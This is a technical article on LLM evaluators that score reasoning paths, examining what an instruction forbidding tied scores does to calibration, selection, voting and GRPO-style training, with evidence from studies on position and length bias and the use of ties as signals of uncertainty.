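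When a question has a fixed list of possible answers, a program can score partial paths without asking the model for a written rating. *STEP* (2026) describes adding a short request for the answer after each step and reading off the probability that the model gives each option. This takes one quick pass through the model per step. The probabilities show which answer the path is leading toward and how strongly, but the model can give a high probability to a wrong answer.

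Ties are a particular problem early in a search. The 2024 simulation included 25 database questions that tree search failed to solve even with a perfect evaluator, but that repeated correction of a complete query did solve. In 12 of them, the search chose wrongly between partial queries with equal scores. This could happen when no attempt had yet led to a correct query, so every first step scored 0. Those scores were correct, and any ranking of the tied steps would have been a guess.

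## What an instruction that all scores must differ does

The quickest way to get rid of ties is a distinct-score instruction, such as "no two paths may receive the same score". This only works with joint scoring, because an evaluator given one path per call has no access to the scores it gave other paths.

### Soft bans, strict bans and ranks

In *You're Hired*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a soft ban on tied scores, then a strict one. They were picking four language models from a pool to work as a team, so the scores were for models rather than reasoning paths. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct interviewed each candidate over four questions and rated the transcript from 1 to 10. The prompt described each band of the scale and reserved 9 and 10 for "technically flawless" answers. In one pool of ten candidates, all models closely related to the interviewer, every candidate still got a 9 or a 9.5,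 although the quality of their answers visibly differed.

The researchers then showed the interviewer up to ten anonymized transcripts at once and asked for new scores. The new prompt included the words "you MUST differentiate between candidates whose answers differ in correctness, depth, or honesty". The interviewer was to give equal scores only to answers that were "genuinely indistinguishable in quality", and only after rereading the transcripts to look for a concrete difference.

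Landesberg's prompt for comparing two responses has a similar rule, that "ties are not allowed unless the responses are truly indistinguishable", and the program accepted a tie as a verdict. A prompt in *The Path Matters* (2026) includes the line "Equal scores are allowed when candidates are truly tied." Taken literally, the two rules permit the same ties and differ only in whether they nudge the evaluator away from ties or toward them. The joint prompt of Buvanesh and colleagues permits equal ratings unconditionally, but for programs it adds that the evaluator should prefer the more robust solution when several appear correct. This gives the evaluator a way to separate correct paths without requiring it to do so.

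Cao and colleagues allowed no ties in a second pool, which had 32 models. They averaged each candidate's scores from three rounds, with the batches mixed differently each time. If some candidates still had the same score, the interviewer had to rank them without ties. The program then spread their scores upward into the gap below the next score. For example, four candidates tied at 8, with the next one at 9, might end up with 8, 8.25, 8.5 and 8.75.

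*RankBuffer* (2026) describes a training method that also forbids ties. Its evaluator ranks answers from worst to best under the rule "Every candidate ID must occur exactly once."

Ranking candidates from 1 to N prevents ties through the output format alone. Astorga, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformulation of Mathematical Optimization Models Using LLMs*, built a search that turns a verbal description of a planning problem into equations that standard software can solve. The search has four stages: variables, the quantity to optimize, equality constraints and inequality constraints. At each stage, GPT-4 generates ten candidates and ranks them. The prompt includes the instruction "Rank the variables from best to worst based on their suitability" and specifies a numbered list with one candidate per number.

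The program rescales the ranks to between 0 and 1, with the middle rank at 0.5. On the simplest reading, five candidates get 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Before the ranking, the program removes candidates that differ only in notation, such as 2x + 3y and 3y + 2x. This eliminates the clearest cases where a tie would have been right. It also leaves only about a fifth of the candidates on average, so many rankings must be short. If only two remain, they get 1 and 0, however small the difference between them.

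### Why distinct scores hide how good a set is

Paths can't all get different scores if there are more paths than values on the scale. With eleven paths and a 1–10 scale, the evaluator has to repeat a score, use one that isn't on the scale, such as 9.5 or 11, or leave a path out. The 128 paths in Buvanesh and colleagues' tests would need a scale with at least 128 values or scoring in small groups. Banning ties within groups of four would not stop two paths from ending up with the same average over several rounds.

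If N equals K, the evaluator has to use every value exactly once. Ten paths on a 1–10 scale always get the scores 1 to 10, whether all the paths are correct or none are. The scores still rank the paths, but they don't measure how good the set is overall.

With fewer paths than values, the evaluator has some room to move all the scores up or down. The average of N different scores on a scale from 1 to K lies between (N + 1)/2 and K − (N − 1)/2. On a 1–10 scale, this gives:

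| Number of paths | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

If five paths are all correct and their scores must differ, the best possible scores are 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6. Divided by ten, these average 0.8, but the right probability for every path is 1.0. The Brier score is (0² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.4²)/5 = 0.06, while five 10s would have given 0. If all five paths are wrong, the lowest possible scores are 1 to 5. Divided by ten, these average 0.3 and have a Brier score of 0.11, compared with 0.01 for five 1s.

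A longer scale reduces the damage. On a 0–100 scale, five correct paths could get 100, 99, 98, 97 and 96, which average 0.98 after dividing by 100. But evaluators mostly give multiples of five on that scale, and 100, 95, 90, 85 and 80 average only 0.9.

Distinct scores also make it harder to show a clear gap between right and wrong. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes questions with several valid answers. For these, it checks whether a model scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Ranks from 1 to N can never meet the second condition. If two correct answers rank highest, they are one rank apart, and the best wrong answer is only one rank below them. More correct answers widen the spread but not the gap. Distinct integer scores from 1 to 10 can sometimes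 meet the condition. If five correct paths score 6 to 10, a wrong path has to score 1, so there can be only one wrong path.

Losing this information matters when a program compares scores from different sets. During the search, Astorga and colleagues' program chooses only between candidates that the evaluator ranked together, so giving the best of a poor group the same 1.0 as the best of a good group does no harm. But to choose between finished formulations, the program averages the values of the steps that led to each one, and these values come partly from ranks in different groups. On a set of 211 complex linear programming problems, the first formulation was correct 43.8% of the time, at least one of three was correct 61.4% of the time, and the program's choice among the three was correct 53.3% of the time. The ranks may not have caused the 8.1-point gap between the last two figures, because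 the values also include rewards for complete formulations.

### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration can fix scores that the ban on ties shifts consistently. Suppose an evaluator scores correct paths from 6 to 10 and wrong paths from 1 to 5. A developer can map 6–10 to a probability of 1 and 1–5 to a probability of 0, which makes calibration perfect. But this mapping turns the distinct scores back into ties, so the ban does not improve calibration. The mapping also fails when a problem has six correct paths, because one of them must score 5 or lower.

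When every set gets the same scores, no map from scores to probabilities can tell an easy problem from a hard one. Take an evaluator that ranks five paths from 1 to 5. On half of the problems all five are correct, and on the other half only one is, which the evaluator always ranks first. Over all problems, first-ranked paths are always correct and paths at each other rank are correct half the time. The best map therefore gives the first rank a probability of 1.0 and each of the others 0.5:

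| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Share of paths correct | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Average recalibrated probability | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Brier score | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The expected calibration error over all paths is zero, but a problem with five correct paths gets the same probabilities as a problem with one. An evaluator with equally good judgment that was allowed to repeat scores could have given five 10s on each easy problem, and one 10 and four 1s on each hard one. To tell the two kinds of problem apart, the developer would need information besides the scores, such as how many paths reach the same final answer.

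### When forbidding ties improves the pick

If k paths tie for the top score and c of them are correct, a random pick among them is correct with probability c/k. When all scores must differ, the evaluator puts one of these k paths first. If that path is correct with probability q, the instruction changes the chance of a correct pick by q − c/k.

If all the tied paths are correct, q and c/k are both 1, and if all are wrong, both are 0. So accuracy can change only when a top tie is mixed, like the one between A, B and D in the running example. Over a whole set of problems,

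change in accuracy = m × (average q − average c/k)

where m is the share of problems with a mixed top tie and both averages cover only those problems. In the example, c/k is 2/3. An evaluator that always puts A or B first gains 33 percentage points on this problem, one that orders the three at random gains nothing, and one that always puts D first loses 67 points.

The gain over many problems is likely to be small. Suppose 45% of problems have a top tie, as with DeepSeek's scores on the 0–100 scale, and a third of these ties are mixed, with half of the tied paths correct. Then m is 0.15. If the evaluator puts a correct path first in 60% of the mixed ties, accuracy rises by 0.15 × (0.60 − 0.50), or 1.5 percentage points. A test on a few hundred problems couldn't reliably detect that.

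The evaluator can beat a random pick if it had detected a difference that rounding hid, or if having to choose makes it re-examine the paths. Cao and colleagues' soft ban includes an explicit instruction to re-examine them, so some of its benefit may come from that instruction and not from the ban. If the evaluator finds no real difference, it has to choose by something else, such as position in the prompt, length or confidence. Choosing by position does no harm on average if the program shuffles the paths. Favoring longer or more confident paths does harm if wrong paths tend to be longer or more confident.

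The formula assumes that the ban separates tied paths without changing the rest of the order, which can be difficult on an integer scale. In the example, A, B and D have a 9, C has an 8 and E has a 7. To keep this order with distinct scores, the evaluator could give the tied paths 10, 9 and 8, but then it has to lower C to 7 and E to 6. It has to work this out before it writes the first score, because it can't go back and change one. If it starts with 9 for A, 10 for B and 8 for C, the highest score left for D is 7, so D ranks below C only because it came later in the list. This helps here because D is wrong, but a correct path in fourth place would have dropped in the same way.

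An evaluator that writes out its reasoning before scoring can plan the scores. Cao and colleagues' separate tie-breaking call is safer, because the program fits the new scores into the gap above the tied score without moving any other candidate.

The same reasoning applies to pruning when paths tie at the cut-off. If a program keeps the best three paths and the third and fourth would otherwise tie, requiring different scores helps only if the evaluator is better than chance at choosing between those two.

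### Thresholds and votes

When all scores must differ, at most K − t + 1 paths can reach a threshold of t on an integer scale from 1 to K. With a threshold of 9 out of 10, that is two paths, however many are correct. Whether a correct path reaches the threshold therefore depends on the other paths scored with it. It can get a 10 if the other four are wrong, but if all five are correct and equally good, it has only a two-in-five chance of a 9 or 10.

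If ten paths must all get different integer scores from 1 to 10, exactly two pass the threshold on every problem, even if all ten are wrong. A developer who filters training data this way throws away good paths on easy problems and keeps bad ones on hard problems. A program that writes paths one by one and stops at the first good one would have to show the evaluator the earlier paths, and the evaluator would have to give a new path a different score even if it was just as good as an earlier one.

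Banning ties can also change the result of a weighted vote. Suppose three paths reach one answer, two reach another, and the evaluator gives all five a 6. The first answer wins by 18 points to 12. With distinct scores, the evaluator might give the three paths 7, 6 and 5 and the other two 10 and 9, and the second answer then wins by 19 to 18. The new result may be better if the scores reflect real differences in quality between the paths, but if they differ only because the instruction requires it, the majority answer loses to arbitrary scoring.

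The chance of this depends on which part of the scale the evaluator uses. When the five paths get the scores 1 to 5, the two paths in the smaller group can get ten different pairs of scores. They win with two of those pairs, 5 and 4 or 5 and 3, so a random order would overturn the majority one time in five. When the scores are 6 to 10, the smaller group gets at most 19 of the 40 points and can never win. Adding five to every score keeps the order the same but can change the outcome of the vote, so ranks are a poor choice of weights.

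### Training on differences within a group

Some training methods force an order on purpose. They build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes a group of answers to the same question and each answer gets a reward. The program turns each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. An answer's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the others in its group. *GRRM* (2026), which applies GRPO to machine translation, points out that an evaluator that ranks a worse answer above a better one pushes the model in the wrong direction.

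If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a proof of a related result for rewards that combine an evaluator's score with the success of the path. If the evaluator gives every path the same score, only success distinguishes the paths, so the evaluator has no effect. Wu and colleagues, who train models to answer questions about images, needed pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and identical scores made such pairs hard to form. Developers therefore have a good reason to want different scores in training.

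RankBuffer gets them by turning the order into evenly spaced rewards. If q answers in a group of G rank below a given answer, that answer's reward is

r = −1 + 2q/(G − 1)

*Voting with the Graph* (2025) uses the same spacing. For the groups of eight in RankBuffer, the rewards run from −1 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.70. The best answer therefore always has an advantage of about 1.43 and the worst about −1.43, apart from a small extra reward for correct formatting. If eight equally good answers had the same reward, the model would not change, but a forced order makes four of them more likely and four less likely.

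In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) skip the rewards and set the advantages directly, in equal steps from 2 for the best answer to −2 for the worst. They argue that reward models learn from comparisons, so they are better at ordering answers than at measuring how far apart they are. The average squared advantage in a group of G answers is 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)), or 1.71 for eight answers. In GRPO it is 1, or 0 if all the rewards are equal. Choi and colleagues prove that the random part of each training update grows with this average.

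GRPO already magnifies small differences in reward because it divides by the group's standard deviation. A group with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 produces advantages just as large as a group with rewards of 0 and 1. Only an exact tie leaves the model unchanged, and the ban on equal scores rules out ties.

The harm depends on how the evaluator orders equally good answers. If the order is random, each answer has an expected advantage of zero and the updates cancel out over many groups, so training is noisier but not biased. If the evaluator consistently favors some trait, such as length, the updates add up and the model learns to write longer answers. In open-ended writing, which RankBuffer and GOPO are designed for, two answers are rarely equally good, so a forced order usually has some basis. In mathematics, however, one problem often has several fully correct paths.

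*From Absolute to Relative* (2026) limits the damage by ranking every correct answer above every incorrect one. A reward model's scores, which can reflect matters of taste, decide the order only among the correct answers and among the incorrect ones. When every answer is correct, some of them still become less likely.

Other methods allow ties. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), an evaluator sorts the correct paths into tiers, and each path's score is the share of the other paths it beats, with a tie counted as half. If A is in the first tier, B and C are in the second and D is in the third, they score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The program then subtracts the average, so if all the paths tie, they all get zero. The judges in *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026), which trains models for embodied agents, can also declare ties. If every candidate in a group has failed outright, the program skips both the ranking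 and the training update, whereas a forced order would teach the model to repeat the least bad failure.

### Forced choice in psychology

Psychologists found the same problem in questionnaires. People who rate themselves on a series of desirable traits tend to give themselves high ratings throughout, much as evaluators give mostly scores near the top of the scale. In a forced-choice questionnaire, respondents instead rank a few statements about different traits from most to least accurate. A trait gets more points the higher its statement is ranked.

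As a result, everyone has the same total. Raymond Cattell introduced the term "ipsative" for such scores in 1944, from the Latin *ipse* ("himself"), because they compare a person's traits with each other. If someone gets more points for diligence than for sociability, diligence is the stronger trait in that person. But a person with a lot of both and a person with little of both can have identical scores. Ranks from 1 to N are also ipsative, because they compare a problem's paths with each other.

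The fixed total also forces the scores to be negatively correlated. If N scores each have variance s² and their average correlation is ρ, the variance of their total is

N s² + N(N − 1) ρ s²

Ranking N paths gives scores that always add up to the same total. Because that total has zero variance, the correlation ρ between two paths' scores must be −1/(N − 1), which is −0.25 for five paths. Correctness, however, is usually positively correlated across paths for the same problem, because paths tend to be correct together on easy problems and wrong together on hard ones.

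Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares developed the best-known statistical repair in *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (2011). In their model, each statement has a hidden appeal to the respondent, and the respondent prefers the statement with the higher appeal. The appeal is a constant μ, plus the person's level of the trait multiplied by a loading λ, plus random noise. For statements i and j, about traits with levels a and b, the difference in appeal is

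(μᵢ − μⱼ) + λᵢa − λⱼb + noise

If a person has d more of both traits, this difference changes by (λᵢ − λⱼ)d. When the loadings are equal, the change is zero, so the choice gives no information about the person's overall level. Otherwise the level affects the choice, most strongly when one statement is worded negatively, so that agreeing with it indicates less of the trait. The model can then estimate the level from many such choices.

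This repair doesn't work for ranked paths, because their loadings are all equal. If all five paths for a problem improve by the same amount, their ranking stays the same, so no statistical method can recover the overall level from the ranks alone. Comparing the paths with something of fixed quality can recover it, because all five would do better in that comparison if they improved.

Astorga and colleagues dropped ranking for complete formulations because each new one would have forced the evaluator to rank all the earlier ones again. Instead, the evaluator compares each formulation with a fixed baseline and gives a score between 0 and 1, where a score above 0.5 favors the new formulation. On problems where the search had found a correct solution, these scores had a correlation of 0.48 with correctness, compared with 0.23 for separate scores from 1 to 100.

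RankBuffer also starts with a fixed point of comparison. Its evaluator first places each new answer among stored answers to the same question, which shows roughly how good the new group is as a whole. The program then discards this information when it converts the final order into the same eight rewards that every group gets.

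## What experiments show when ties are forbidden or allowed

Forbidding tied scores improves selection only if the evaluator does better than a random pick among the paths it would otherwise have tied. A developer should be able to test this easily by having a model score its own reasoning paths together, on problems with known answers, and then repeating the scoring with one added line that forbids equal scores. No published study seems to have done this.

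Buvanesh and colleagues came closest to testing what happens when a model must give each of its own reasoning paths a different score. Their models scored their own paths on problems with known answers, but the prompts always allowed ties. Cao and colleagues discouraged ties, but only in a second round of scoring, when the evaluator also saw the candidates' transcripts side by side for the first time. Any improvement in that round could be due entirely to seeing the transcripts together.

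The remaining evidence is indirect because in most of the experiments an evaluator chose between two texts that other models had written, and several experiments measured agreement with a preference, or just consistency, instead of correctness. They can still show whether an evaluator that rates two texts as equal can tell them apart when it must choose, and what it bases its choice on when it can't.

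### Ties that hide a real preference

The best evidence that an evaluator can break its own ties comes from Landesberg. GPT-5 first scored thousands of answers to everyday requests one at a time, on a scale from 0 to 100. It then compared 7,000 pairs of answers to the same request and replied A, B or tie. The prompt for these comparisons discouraged ties but allowed them. Ties fell from 59.8% of the pairs under separate scoring to 3.9% under direct comparison.

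In 3,662 of these pairs, the two separate scores were equal although the reference scores differed. When GPT-5 compared the answers directly, it chose one as better 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% for pairs with close reference scores to 94.1% for pairs whose reference scores were far apart. Many of the equal scores therefore did not reflect differences that GPT-5 could recognize, including some large ones.

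Over all 7,000 pairs, agreement with the reference rose from 60.5% to 80.6%, with half credit for ties. Recovery, the share of the possible gain over a random pick, rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The recovery figure is inflated because 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately bad answer that was easy to spot.

The experiment also made two changes at once: GPT-5 received the answers together for the first time, and it received the instruction about ties. In joint scoring, the evaluator already receives the paths together, so adding a distinct-score instruction would probably have a smaller effect than the two changes combined. The result also may not carry over to a model that has to find its own mistake in a calculation, because the answers came from Llama models and the reference was a quality score.

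Best-of-N selection needs one winner from a whole set, and here pairwise comparison did worse. In a stricter test, Landesberg had two evaluators choose among four answers and counted the calls and tokens. The table shows the recovery for each method:

| Evaluator | Prompts | Four separate scores | All six pairs | Four of the six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
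| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Comparing all six pairs used more than twice as many tokens as separate scoring and still gave worse picks, though the samples are small and the 11-point drop for GPT-5 could be chance. GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was 79.8%, nearly four times its recovery on the full 5,000 prompts, so the small and large tests aren't comparable. In an earlier, larger analysis of 3,741 prompts, recovery was higher with pairwise comparison (51.3%) than with separate scores (20.7%), but almost none of those prompts had verdicts for all six pairs.

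Part of the problem may be that picking a winner in every pair doesn't guarantee a single overall winner. Suppose an evaluator compares four answers in pairs and decides each comparison by a coin flip. The probability that one answer wins all three of its comparisons is 4 × (1/2)³, or one half. The rest of the time, two or three answers share the lead with two wins each. A better evaluator produces fewer of these ties, but a program that forbids ties between pairs still needs a rule for ties in the final count.

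### What decides a forced choice

An evaluator that has to choose without a good reason often chooses based on the order of the options. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarize 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. Four evaluators then compared every pair of summaries of the same article in both orders, and they couldn't call a tie. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of the 1,200 pairs, depending on the evaluator and on whether the article came before or after the summaries in the prompt.

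When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary was listed first in both orders for 52% of the pairs, and whichever was listed second for 1%. An evaluator choosing at random would also contradict itself half the time, but it would favor the two positions equally. When the article came last, DeepSeek-V3.1 leaned toward the second summary instead. In seven of the eight combinations of evaluator and layout, the evaluator favored the summary next to the article.

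Length also influenced the verdicts. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons before the researchers enforced the length limit and 57% afterwards. Shuffling the paths doesn't reduce this bias, and a program can't make the paths equally long without rewriting them.

Some forced choices were not arbitrary. In some groups of three summaries, an evaluator chose the same winner within each pair regardless of which summary was presented first. These choices almost always formed a consistent ranking, and at most 1.7% of these groups contained a cycle in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A.

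Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared forced choices with human judgments in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*. They gave four small open models a search query and two passages, one of which human assessors had rated more relevant. The models had to choose one passage, then choose again with the order swapped. On queries from 2019, the models changed their choice for 32% to 45% of the pairs. When they chose the same passage both times, their choice matched the human ratings 85% to 93% of the time.

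Qwen3-8B had the sharpest split, contradicting itself on 45.4% of the pairs and answering correctly on 92.7% of the others. When a model contradicts itself, exactly one of its two answers is right, so a single call with the passages in random order is right half the time on those pairs. A single forced choice from Qwen3-8B was therefore right about 73% of the time overall. That average combines fairly reliable decisions with decisions no better than chance, and a single verdict isn't enough to tell which kind it is.

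High confidence didn't show that a choice was reliable. On about three quarters of the pairs where swapping the passages changed the models' choice, they gave each choice a probability above 0.95. The models also contradicted themselves on nearly a third of the pairs that matched one of the most relevant passages with an irrelevant one, so a contradiction didn't mean that the passages were equally good.

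### Position bias when ties are available

Allowing ties doesn't remove position bias. In the identical-text test by Gondara and colleagues, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B often failed to call a tie. Its average verdict was 0.92 on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favor the text shown first.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B nearly always passed this test, but they still had a position bias when the texts differed. To measure it, the researchers compared 500 responses with a fixed response to the same prompt, first in one order and then in the other. The average verdicts can be written as

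original order: q + b

reversed order: −q + b

where q is the preference for the response itself and b is the preference for first place. Adding the two averages and dividing by two gives b. It was −0.33 for DeepSeek and Qwen, which favored second place, and 0.89 for Nemotron, which strongly favored first place.

This helps explain why the tournament by Gondara and colleagues produced few ties but poor picks. The program compared responses in list order, so the first response on the list always appeared first in its pairs and the last always appeared second. With four responses, DeepSeek picked the last one on the list for 44.6% of prompts and Nemotron picked the first one for 67.5%, although list order was almost unrelated to quality. Without position bias, both figures would have been about 25%.

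Scoring one path at a time doesn't fully avoid the problem either. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that some evaluators tend to prefer the first score listed in the rubric and others the last. But this bias applies to every path in the same way, so it shifts scores up or down without favoring one path because of its place among the others.

Once an evaluator has made forced choices, no later analysis of them can recover the missing ties. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove this for a single comparison. Let u be the probability that the honest verdict would be a tie, and let r be the probability of A when the evaluator has to choose. The three honest verdicts could then have the probabilities

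tie: u

A: (1 − u) × r

B: (1 − u) × (1 − r)

When ties are forbidden, the share of calls in which an evaluator chooses path A doesn't show how often it saw no difference between the paths. If it chooses A in 60 of 100 calls, it may have had a preference every time, or it may have seen no difference in 80 of the calls and chosen A in 60% of those. A developer who wants to measure how often the evaluator can't tell the paths apart has to allow ties.

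### What an "equal" option changes

Zarei and colleagues repeated their comparisons with an "equal" option. Outright reversals, where swapping the order of a pair changed the winner, fell in seven of the eight combinations of evaluator and layout. But many pairs now got "equal" in one order and a winner in the other. When these count as disagreements too, total disagreement between the two orders rose in six of the eight combinations.

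With GPT-5-mini and the article first, for example, outright reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, but another 26.4% of the pairs got "equal" in only one order. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "equal" on just one of 1,200 pairs in that layout, yet its reversals rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, so adding the option changed how it chose between A and B. Changing the wording about ties can therefore affect pairs that were never close to a tie, and a line that forbids equal scores might do the same.

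The option worked better when the evaluator judged four qualities separately and analyzed the summaries in writing before each verdict. These are the disagreement rates for GPT-4o-mini with the article last:

| | No "equal" option | "Equal" option |
|---|---|---|
| No written analysis | 82.2% | 61.1% |
| Written analysis first | 63.2% | 36.4% |

The combination gave the lowest disagreement for every evaluator and layout, 44% to 65% lower than with neither. But most of this consistency came from verdicts of "equal". The evaluators answered "equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. Nobody checked whether the summaries were equally good, so the study doesn't show how many of these ties were correct.

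*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) compared evaluators' choices with human judgments. The evaluators could always call a tie, and five versions of the prompt told them more and more strongly to ignore citations and other features of presentation. In one set of 100 pairs, both answers were correct, but one gave a complete chain of reasoning while the other left out or weakened a necessary step. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs.

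Under the second-strictest prompt, which put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer in 71.5% of its verdicts and called a tie in the rest. DeepSeek V4-Flash chose it in 79%. Under the strictest prompt, a "tie-required" version meant as a stress test, both fell to between 11% and 15%, and GPT-5.5 fell to 2%. All three models could still tell the answers apart. When a first call restated both answers without citations but kept their reasoning, and a second call compared the restated answers, the models chose the complete answer at least 97% of the time, at five to six times the cost.

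Encouraging ties can therefore hide differences, just as a coarse scale does. It did much less harm when one answer was correct and the other wrong, with accuracy at or above 93% in all the reported settings. This result is more important for best-of-N selection on problems with a definite answer, because either of two tied correct paths gives the right answer. The lost distinction matters more if the program keeps paths as training data, because a missing step can do damage there.

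A tie is the right verdict when one answer is only slightly more specific than the other, as in another set of 100 pairs. At least one of the two people judging called a tie in 96 of them. With moderately strict prompts, the evaluators called ties 96% to 100% of the time. With a plain prompt that also allowed ties, GPT-5.5 chose the less specific answer in 50.5% of its verdicts because that answer had citations.

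Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, allow ties when comparing reasoning paths. A model writes eight solutions, and a knockout tournament picks one. In each match, several evaluators look at different aspects, such as the logic or the units. An evaluator can answer "no preference" and not vote, because a forced choice between two equally right or equally wrong solutions would only add noise. If the votes are split evenly, the program picks the winner at random.

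In one match, two solutions counted the ways to arrange seven numbers around a circle. One wrongly counted rotations as the same arrangement and got 8, while the other got the correct 56. Four evaluators preferred the second solution. The fifth checked units, which the problem doesn't have, so it had no preference, and a ban on ties would have made its vote arbitrary.

The tournament gave the best results in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task, compared with a majority vote, a reward model and separate yes-or-no approvals. Guan and Du don't report a version without the "no preference" option, so it's unknown how much of the gain came from that option. The evaluators were also different models from the ones that wrote the solutions, so this wasn't self-scoring. But the method does show that a program can pick a single winner even when evaluators are allowed to declare no preference.

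### Ties as a sign of uncertainty

A tie for the top score can also be a sign that the chosen answer may be wrong. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) had four models answer multiple-choice questions by scoring each option from 0 to 100 in a separate call. A program then chose the highest-scoring option and broke ties with a fixed rule that ignored the order of the options. Across the models and two benchmarks, accuracy was 31% to 56% on questions with a tie for the top score and 64% to 97% on the others.

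Some of that difference is unavoidable because at most one option is correct. If two options tie and one of them is right, a random pick between them is right only half the time. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, at least 70% of the ties included the correct option, so the model had often narrowed the options without ruling out the correct one.

These results also put a limit on what perfect tie-breaking could achieve. The table shows accuracy on MMLU if every tie went the wrong way, with the actual rule, and if every tie went the right way:

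| Model | Worst tie-breaking | Actual rule | Best tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% | 67.5% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0% | 55.9% | 68.3% |

Even breaking every tie correctly would gain these models only 11 or 12 percentage points, because in about two thirds of their errors a wrong option scored strictly higher than the correct one. The possible gain was smaller for GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had fewer ties that could affect the result.

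The same models also answered the questions in the usual way, choosing one option with all of them in view. Because this forces a choice within a set and the questions have known correct answers, it is one of the closer substitutes for the missing experiment. Compared with scoring each option separately, Qwen's accuracy rose to 74.3% and Llama's to 59.1%, while GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about a point worse. Options such as "all of the above", which make little sense on their own, explain only about 1.3 points of Qwen's gain of almost seven. But this format made the answers sensitive to the order of the options. When the researchers rotated them, the chosen answer changed on 31% of the questions for Qwen and 55% for Llama.

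Ties between votes can be a similar warning sign, although position bias may cause them. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) combined four verdicts on each pair of answers, using two differently worded prompts, each with the answers in both orders. When the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B was lowered from 1 to 0, so that repeated calls nearly always gave the same verdict, two-to-two splits rose from 19.1% to 38.8%. In 905 of the 929 splits at temperature 0, all four verdicts favored whichever answer came first.

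An evaluator can produce these ties even if it prefers the correct answer on average. Suppose it chooses the correct answer with probability 0.6 in either order. Four votes then split evenly 35% of the time. If the probability is instead 1 when the correct answer comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, the average is still 0.6, but the votes split evenly 64% of the time.

Splits rose by 36.8 points on pairs for which Qwen had only a weak preference at temperature 1, but by only 0.7 points on pairs for which it had clearly favored the correct answer. So a split vote did indicate a hard decision, even though the individual votes depended on position.

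How the program handles such a tie can reverse a conclusion. When a split vote counted as no decision, lowering the temperature appeared to reduce accuracy by 1.88 points. When a coin flip settled it, lowering the temperature appeared to raise accuracy by 7.97 points. Both estimates are uncertain because they rest on 40 pairs, but the 9.84-point gap between them is simply half the increase in ties.

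A tie is useful as a warning only if it is fairly rare. Landesberg found that two or more answers shared GPT-5's top score for 99% of 500 sampled prompts, so the gap between the two highest scores was nearly always zero. That gap had almost no correlation (0.01) with how much checking against the reference scores would have improved the choice of answer.

The level of the tied scores was more informative. On a scale from 0 to 1, a check improved the quality of the pick by 0.124 on average when the answers tied with an average score below 0.7, but by only 0.052 when that average was above 0.9. Requiring an evaluator to give different scores obscures both the tie and the level of the scores.

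### When breaking a tie is worth it

Whether a program should force a decision depends on what else it could do with the tie. Feng and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to a wrong pick, 0 to a correct one and c to no decision. In a scoring step, c could stand for the cost of running a test or asking a person. If the evaluator is right on a share q of the pairs it would have tied, a forced decision costs 1 − q on average, so it is worthwhile when

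1 − q < c

For the pairs that GPT-5 had tied in Landesberg's test, the chance of choosing the worse answer when forced to pick (1 − q) was about 0.34 when the answers were close in quality and 0.06 when they were far apart. It is 0.5 for a pair on which the evaluator changes its choice when the order of the answers changes. A program with no fallback for ties has to toss a coin, which is also wrong half the time, so forcing a choice helps if the evaluator has any real ability to tell the answers apart.

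Forcing a choice worked best when coarse scores, given separately, had hidden a clear difference between two texts and a strong evaluator then saw them together. It worked worst when the evaluator could distinguish the texts by little except position or presentation, or when the program always put the same candidate first. A developer can check which case applies by repeating a sample of the comparisons in the opposite order. If a preference disappears after the swap, it is not worth forcing a choice.

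The final answers also indicate whether breaking a tie between reasoning paths could help. On a problem with one correct answer, tied paths that reach the same answer are all right or all wrong, so breaking the tie can't improve the choice. If their answers differ, at least one is wrong, and the evaluator can check that disagreement, as GPT-OSS-20B did when it compared 576 and 1/576.

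## How to get finer scores without forbidding ties

Many ties arise only because the evaluator has to output a whole number. A program can recover the finer differences between paths from the probabilities the evaluator assigned to each possible score, or from several scores for the same path, and still leave equally good paths tied.

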